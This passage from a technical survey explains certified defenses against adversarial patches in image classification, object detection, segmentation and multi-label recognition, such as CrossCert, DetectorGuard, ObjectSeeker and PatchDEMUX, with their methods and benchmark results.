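The team also tested the defenses on the 500 attacked ImageNet images. With 16-pixel patches, the attack fooled the base model on most images. MRCert returned a correct label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images on which the base model was wrong. PatchCURE did so for none of them, as the proof implies. With 32-pixel patches, MRCert's share was 24.8%.

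PatchCURE nevertheless gave the correct label more often. With 32-pixel patches, it was right on 62.2% of the attacked images, compared with 49.0% for MRCert. MRCert has to allow for a second patch that these images did not contain, and this apparently lowers its accuracy. An operator who acts on the label whether or not it has a certificate would be better off with PatchCURE. MRCert makes sense if the operator treats certified and uncertified labels differently.

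A missing certificate is poor evidence of an attack. With 16-pixel patches, up to 42% of clean images lack a certificate, so an operator who treated each missing certificate as an alert would get up to 4,200 false alerts in the example with 10,000 images. One-mask agreement produces fewer false alerts, even with larger patches.

A certificate applies only if the image is clean or carries a single patch no larger than the stated size. It guarantees only that the label is the one the defense would give the clean original, and that label may be wrong. If the base model mislabels a clean image and gives it the same label under every combination of three masks, the defense certifies that label.

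Computing the certificates for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images took 34 hours on one Nvidia 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image. This is feasible partly because MRCert, like PatchCURE, masks the feature map instead of the image. It is still far too slow for a moving car, but it might be fast enough for a checkpoint.

### CrossCert and labels that stay free of alerts

MRCert raises no alerts. An operator who wants both recovered labels and alerts could run PatchCleanser alongside a detector that checks one-mask agreement, but the two don't combine well. PatchCleanser needs its second round of masks only when the one-mask predictions disagree, which is exactly when the detector raises an alert. The operator would see an alert every time PatchCleanser had to recover a label, even when it succeeded.

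*CrossCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2024) replaces the detector with a second recovery defense. Double masking supplies the label, and voting on strips supplies a second label to compare with it. CrossCert raises an alert if the two labels differ, or if double masking finds no prediction that passes its test and falls back on the majority prediction.

If both defenses have a recovery certificate for the same clean image and give it the same label, no patch can change either label, so no patch can make the labels differ. The fallback needed a small change because the original PatchCleanser sometimes reaches the correct label of a certified image by majority. CrossCert tests every first mask, not only those with a minority prediction. The mask that hides the patch then always passes, so a certified image never reaches the fallback.

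Zhou and colleagues call the result unwavering certification, meaning that every patched version keeps the label of the clean image and raises no alert. Of the certificates discussed so far, only this one rules out provoked alerts in a system that can raise them. Their example is a passport photograph that a self-service counter can match to its owner without a warning, even if the owner's face is injured or partly covered.

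CrossCert can also certify detection for images on which both defenses might fail. For each patch position, it lists the wrong labels an attacker might get from double masking without triggering the fallback, and those an attacker might get from voting. If no position has a wrong label on both lists, the image gets a detection certificate. For example, a patch in the upper left of a stop sign might be able to change double masking's label only to "give way" and voting's only to "no entry". The attacker can't make the two wrong labels match, so a wrong answer always comes with an alert.

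The table shows CrossCert's results on ImageNet with a vision transformer. Clean accuracy ignores alerts.

| Patch size | Clean accuracy | Certified for detection | Certified for recovery | Certified for correct label without alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81.7% | 67.8% | 61.9% | 44.7% |
| 2% | 81.8% | 63.2% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| 3% | 81.6% | 59.5% | 54.6% | 35.5% |

Voting seems to be what limits the figure in the last column. In the MRCert comparison, a voting defense taken from CrossCert certified 41.2% of ImageNet images against a 32-pixel patch, barely more than the 39.5% in that column. A stronger second defense would probably raise the 39.5%, but it would have to fail on different images than double masking does, or comparing the two would catch few errors.

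CrossCert is weaker at plain detection than the best detectors. At 2%, ViP certified 74.0% of images in the same test, although part of its lead probably comes from a better-trained base model.

CrossCert also raises false alerts. The voting defense in the MRCert comparison labelled 71.4% of clean images correctly. If CrossCert's voting defense was equally accurate, double masking was right and voting wrong on at least 10.4% of clean images, and each of these raises an alert. That is at least 1,040 false alerts in the example with 10,000 images. This minimum is less than half the 2,408 from one-mask agreement, but the true number could be considerably higher.

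The certificates took about 41 hours to compute for ImageNet and 9 hours for the CIFAR datasets, on a machine with four graphics cards. Double masking accounted for 83.3% of the time, voting for 16.5%, and the comparison for 0.2%. Unlike MRCert's certificates, these certificates start from a clean image, so they suit the passport example, where the authority can check the reference photograph in advance, better than road signs, where the first image may already show a sticker.

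## The two guarantees in object detection, segmentation and multi-label recognition

Many vision systems return more than a single label. An object detector draws a labelled box around each car or pedestrian, a segmentation model labels every pixel, and a multi-label classifier lists everything in the picture. Certificates for these systems cover one object, one pixel or one label at a time, so a single image can have a guarantee for some parts and not for others. (Object detection means finding objects. It is unrelated to attack detection, which means raising an alert.)

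### Alerts for missing objects

The main patch attack on object detectors is the hiding attack, which makes the model miss an object that is there. Researchers have evaded object detectors by wearing T-shirts with a printed pattern, and a patch can also hide objects in a distant part of the image. Xiang and Mittal (2021), in *DetectorGuard*, proposed a defense that compares an ordinary object detector with a cruder but more robust model:

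1. The ordinary object detector draws its boxes on the full image.
2. BagNet-33, whose small receptive fields limit what a patch can reach, computes a feature map. A classifier slides an 8×8 window over the map and scores each position for every type of object and for background. It sets negative evidence to zero, as PatchGuard does.
3. The defense adds up the scores for each cell and marks the cells where the evidence for some object is above a threshold. It ignores which object it is.
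4. Each box from step 1 erases the marks inside it. If a dense cluster of marks remains, the defense raises an alert. Otherwise it returns the boxes.

If a patch hides a pedestrian from the object detector, no predicted box erases the marks on the pedestrian, so the defense raises an alert.

BagNet is a weak classifier, but most of its mistakes are harmless on clean images. If it misses a dog that the object detector has found, there are no marks to erase and no alert follows. Only marks on empty background cause false alerts, and a high threshold makes such marks rare. However, an object that BagNet misses cannot be certified, so its weakness reduces the number of certified objects.

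To certify an object, the developer goes through every patch position and sets the evidence that the patch can reach to zero, the lowest value an attacker can cause. The object is certified if a cluster of marks remains inside its true box for every position and the object detector finds the object on the clean image. The certificate guarantees that, under any attack, either some box will cover at least part of the object or the defense will raise an alert. The box may still have the wrong label or be far too large. Xiang and Mittal argue that a car that mistakes an oncoming vehicle for a pedestrian will still stop.

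The certificate is for one object, but the alert covers the whole image. When the defense flags one pedestrian as possibly missing, it withholds the boxes for all the others too.

The usual measure of clean performance is average precision, which combines the share of boxes that are correct with the share of objects that the model finds. On PASCAL VOC, a dataset with 20 types of object, DetectorGuard lowered the average precision of the detector YOLOv4 from 92.9% to 92.4%, when an image with a false alert is counted as having no boxes. DetectorGuard raised a false alert on about 4% of clean images at the setting where YOLOv4 finds 80% of the objects.

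However, against a 32×32 patch on a 416×416 image, only 24.6% of VOC objects had certificates when the patch was far from the object, and only 7.5% when it was on the object. Replacing YOLOv4 with a hypothetical object detector that makes no mistakes on clean images raised these figures only to 28.6% and 8.3%, so BagNet was the main limitation. Small objects were another problem, because more than 15% of the objects in VOC are smaller than the patch, as are more than 44% of those in MS COCO, a harder dataset with 80 types of object.

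### Finding the object despite the patch

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) provides recovery instead of an alert. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image and masks each side of every line in turn, which gives 120 masked images. If a line misses the patch, one of its two masked images is free of the patch. The masks are the same for every patch size and shape, although each certificate still applies only to a stated size and shape.

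The same object may now appear in dozens of masked images, so the defense has to merge the boxes:

1. Run the object detector on the full image to get the base boxes, and on the 120 masked images to get the masked boxes.
2. Discard a masked box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a base box with the same label, since both probably show the same object.
3. Group the remaining masked boxes by overlap and merge each group into one box.
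4. Return the base boxes and the merged boxes.

On a clean image, step 2 removes most masked boxes. If a patch hides a motorbike in the full image, the motorbike has no base box, so step 2 does not remove its masked boxes and they end up in the output.

An attacker who controls the base boxes could try to use step 2 to remove good masked boxes. Suppose the true box of a motorbike has an area of 100, and a patch-free part of the image gives a masked box with an area of 50. Of those 50 units, 45 lie inside the true box and 5 outside. A base box can remove this masked box only by covering more than 30 of its 50 units. At most 5 of those lie outside the true box, so the base box covers more than 25 units of the true box. Whether or not the masked box is removed, the output has a box with the right label that covers more than a quarter of the true box.

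For a masked box m and a true box g, the guaranteed share of the object is

(0.6 × area of m − area of m outside g) / area of g

An object is certified if, for every patch position, at least one masked image without the patch gives a box that covers more than a chosen minimum share of the object. The main tests set this minimum at zero, so covering any part of the object is enough. With a higher minimum, the share of objects certified drops sharply for patches on the object but changes little for patches elsewhere.

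Xiang and colleagues ran both defenses on the same object detector, YOLOR, against a square patch covering 1% of the image. The last three columns give the share of certified objects at settings where the model detects 80% of VOC objects and 60% of COCO objects on clean images. A patch counts as distant if it is more than 10% of the image size away from the object.

| Dataset and defense | Average precision, clean | Clean images with an alert | Certified, distant patch | Certified, close patch | Certified, patch on object |
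|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, undefended | 94.3% | none | none | none | none |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0% | 5.2% | 32.7% | 25.1% | 12.0% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker, any label | 93.2% | none | 61.9% | 49.8% | 21.5% |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker, right label | 92.9% | none | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| COCO, undefended | 70.3% | none | none | none | none |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6% | 2.4% | 13.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
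| COCO, ObjectSeeker, any label | 69.8% | none | 44.6% | 31.8% | 18.1% |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker, right label | 69.3% | none | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |

The last column compares most closely with the classification figures, because the team found the same result whether the patch could be anywhere or only on the object.

In object detection, recovery certifies more objects than attack detection does, which is the reverse of the usual order in classification. This is partly because DetectorGuard's certificates depend on BagNet, while ObjectSeeker uses the full object detector throughout.

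Recovery is also easier in object detection than in classification. A classifier outputs one label, so double masking needs correct predictions under every pair of masks. An object detector returns a list, and a hiding attack succeeds only if it removes an object from that list. ObjectSeeker adds the objects it detects in masked images to the list, so for each patch position it needs only one good box from one patch-free image. However, the certificate doesn't rule out false boxes, so an attacker may still be able to make a car brake for a pedestrian who isn't there.

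An ObjectSeeker variant that raised an alert whenever a masked box survived step 2 would add false alerts without certifying more objects by the same test. On a certified object, a good masked box either survives and causes an alert, or a base box that covers part of the object has removed it. The condition for a certificate is unchanged, so both versions certify the same objects.

DetectorGuard's remaining advantage is speed. It takes about twice as long as the undefended object detector on one graphics card, whereas ObjectSeeker needs 121 model runs at its default setting. ObjectSeeker is faster with fewer lines but certifies fewer objects, and if its running time is kept below about 20 times that of the undefended detector, it certifies fewer than DetectorGuard. With eight graphics cards and some further optimization, ObjectSeeker took 40 milliseconds per VOC image.

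### A guarantee for every pixel

A segmentation model labels each pixel of an image, for example as "road", "car" or "sky". Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues (2022) showed in *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* that a patch covering 1% of the image, placed on a car's rear window, could change the labels across a large part of the scene.

Masking is harder to use in segmentation because the pixels under the mask need labels too. The defense Demasked Smoothing therefore has a second model fill in the masked region from its surroundings before the segmentation model processes the image. The proofs still hold because the second model never receives a patch that the mask hides. Without the filling step, the segmentation model treats the black area as an object. In a test on 200 images, leaving out this step reduced the share of correct pixels with a detection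 certificate from 62.9% to 21.2%, and with a recovery certificate from 47.1% to 18.6%.

For detection, the defense slides a vertical masking band, at least as wide as the patch, across the image. It applies one-mask agreement to each pixel separately and raises an alert on every pixel whose label changes under any of the masks. Each alert covers a single pixel, so the labels elsewhere remain usable. If a pixel is certified, a patch cannot change its label without raising an alert on that pixel.

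Recovery uses a vote among five masked versions of the image. The defense divides the image into columns as wide as the patch and leaves every fifth column visible in each version, so each column is visible in exactly one. A patch can touch at most two neighbouring columns, so it can change at most two of the five votes. If the model gives a pixel the same label in all five versions, at least three of those labels will stay the same under attack, and so will the majority.

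The table shows the results for the segmentation model BEiT-B on ADE20K, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes with 150 classes. Mean overlap is the usual measure of clean performance. For each class, it divides the area where the predicted and true regions overlap by the total area they cover, then averages over the classes.

| | Detection, 1% patch | Recovery, 0.5% patch |
|---|---|---|
| Mean overlap on clean images | 53.1%, ignoring alerts | 24.9% |
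| Pixels correct and certified | 63.6% | 46.2% |
| Correct pixels with a false alert | 20.0% | no alerts |
| Certified recall, large classes | 57.3% | 41.3% |
| Certified recall, all classes | 32.6% | 13.0% |

Detection certifies 17 percentage points more of the pixels than recovery, even against a patch twice as large. Yatsura and colleagues consider the two certificates not comparable and tested them separately. But recovery gets worse as the patch grows, so the gap would probably be wider at equal patch sizes.

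The false alert ratio implies that BEiT-B labels about 79% of pixels correctly. Detection therefore certifies about 80% of those pixels and recovery about 58%. In the best-controlled comparison on ImageNet, which used a 2% patch, the figures were 88% for detection and 73% for recovery.

The bigger difference from classification is in clean performance. Double masking lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by less than one point, whereas recovery here cuts mean overlap by more than half. Each vote in Demasked Smoothing is based on only a fifth of the image, and the second model generates the rest. Yatsura's team thought it unclear how to extend PatchCleanser to segmentation, since masked pixels need a label. Filling in the masked regions seems to remove this obstacle, because double masking could then be applied to each pixel separately, with the same proof. That might preserve more of the clean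 performance, but it would require many more model runs.

The share of certified pixels also overstates how well both methods perform, because large areas such as walls, roads and sky account for most of those pixels. One simplified baseline labelled much of nearly every scene "wall" and had a mean overlap of 0.4%, yet 28% of all pixels were correct and certified. Certified recall is the certified share of each class's area, averaged over the classes, so small classes count as much as large ones. Recovery's certified recall over all classes is only 13.0%. The large classes in the table are those that cover, on average, more than 20% of the area of an image in which they appear.

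Yatsura's team also estimated how many pixels would be certified on images that already contain a patch. The defense must then tolerate two patches, which requires nine votes instead of five. For a patch covering only 0.1% of the image, they estimated that 42.0% of ADE20K pixels would be certified.

### One decision per label

A photograph of a park might have the labels "dog", "bicycle" and "person". *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies double masking to each one. The 80 labels in COCO allow 2^80 combinations, and a certificate for a whole combination would fail if even one label were vulnerable. Each run of the model produces predictions for all 80 labels, so the defense takes little longer than it would for a single label.

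For each label, the developer checks whether the answer is correct under every pair of masks. A label that is present and passes will be in the output regardless of what the patch does. A label that fails counts as missed if it is present and as a false addition if it is absent. From these counts, the developer computes the lowest precision and recall that an attacker could cause. Unlike ObjectSeeker's certificate, this one also limits false additions.

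These worst-case counts assume the attacker can exploit every vulnerable label at once, which a single patch often can't do. Suppose "dog" and "bicycle" are vulnerable only to a patch in the lower left, and "person" only to one at the top. None of the three has a certificate of its own, but a patch can remove at most two of them, so at least one remains. Jacob's team therefore records the positions where each label is vulnerable. For a patch hidden by mask M, only the pairs that include M matter, because the double-masking proof uses no others. The developer then finds the position where a patch could do the most damage.

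The team tested the defense with a vision transformer and 36 masks against a patch covering 2% of the image. The certified figures are for recovery and account for the patch position.

| Dataset | Undefended, clean | Defended, clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 91.1% | 85.3% | 44.9% |
| VOC | 96.1% | 92.6% | 56.0% |

All figures are average precision, calculated here from labels instead of boxes. Without the positions, the certified figure for COCO would be 41.8%. The defense lowers clean average precision on COCO by 5.9 points, a much larger reduction than double masking caused on ImageNet, although the measures differ. The team suggests that small objects are one reason for the low certified figures.

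PatchDEMUX raises no alerts, and its tests include no detection defense for comparison. However, the same design would work with one-mask agreement for each label. An alert would then cover one label, so the system could report "dog" and "bicycle" and mark "person" as uncertain. As in classification, detection would certify at least as many labels as recovery. It is not known how many more, but the difference could be large for small objects.

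### Models that combine images and language

Vision-language-action models turn camera images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. *CertVLA* (2026) describes a certified defense for such models against physical attacks. Because movements are continuous, the defense has no labels to compare and relies instead on the consistency of the robot's actions, calibrated over whole episodes.

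Yang, Montague and colleagues (2026) certify predictions against changes in the shape, size or style of what an image shows, but not against patches (*Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models*). For language models that also accept images, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes certifying the whole system as still challenging. Existing guarantees mostly apply to single components, such as the image encoder, and not to the text the model writes. A mask-based defense would also have to define when two answers agree, which is hard because two masked versions of an image may lead to differently worded answers with the same meaning.
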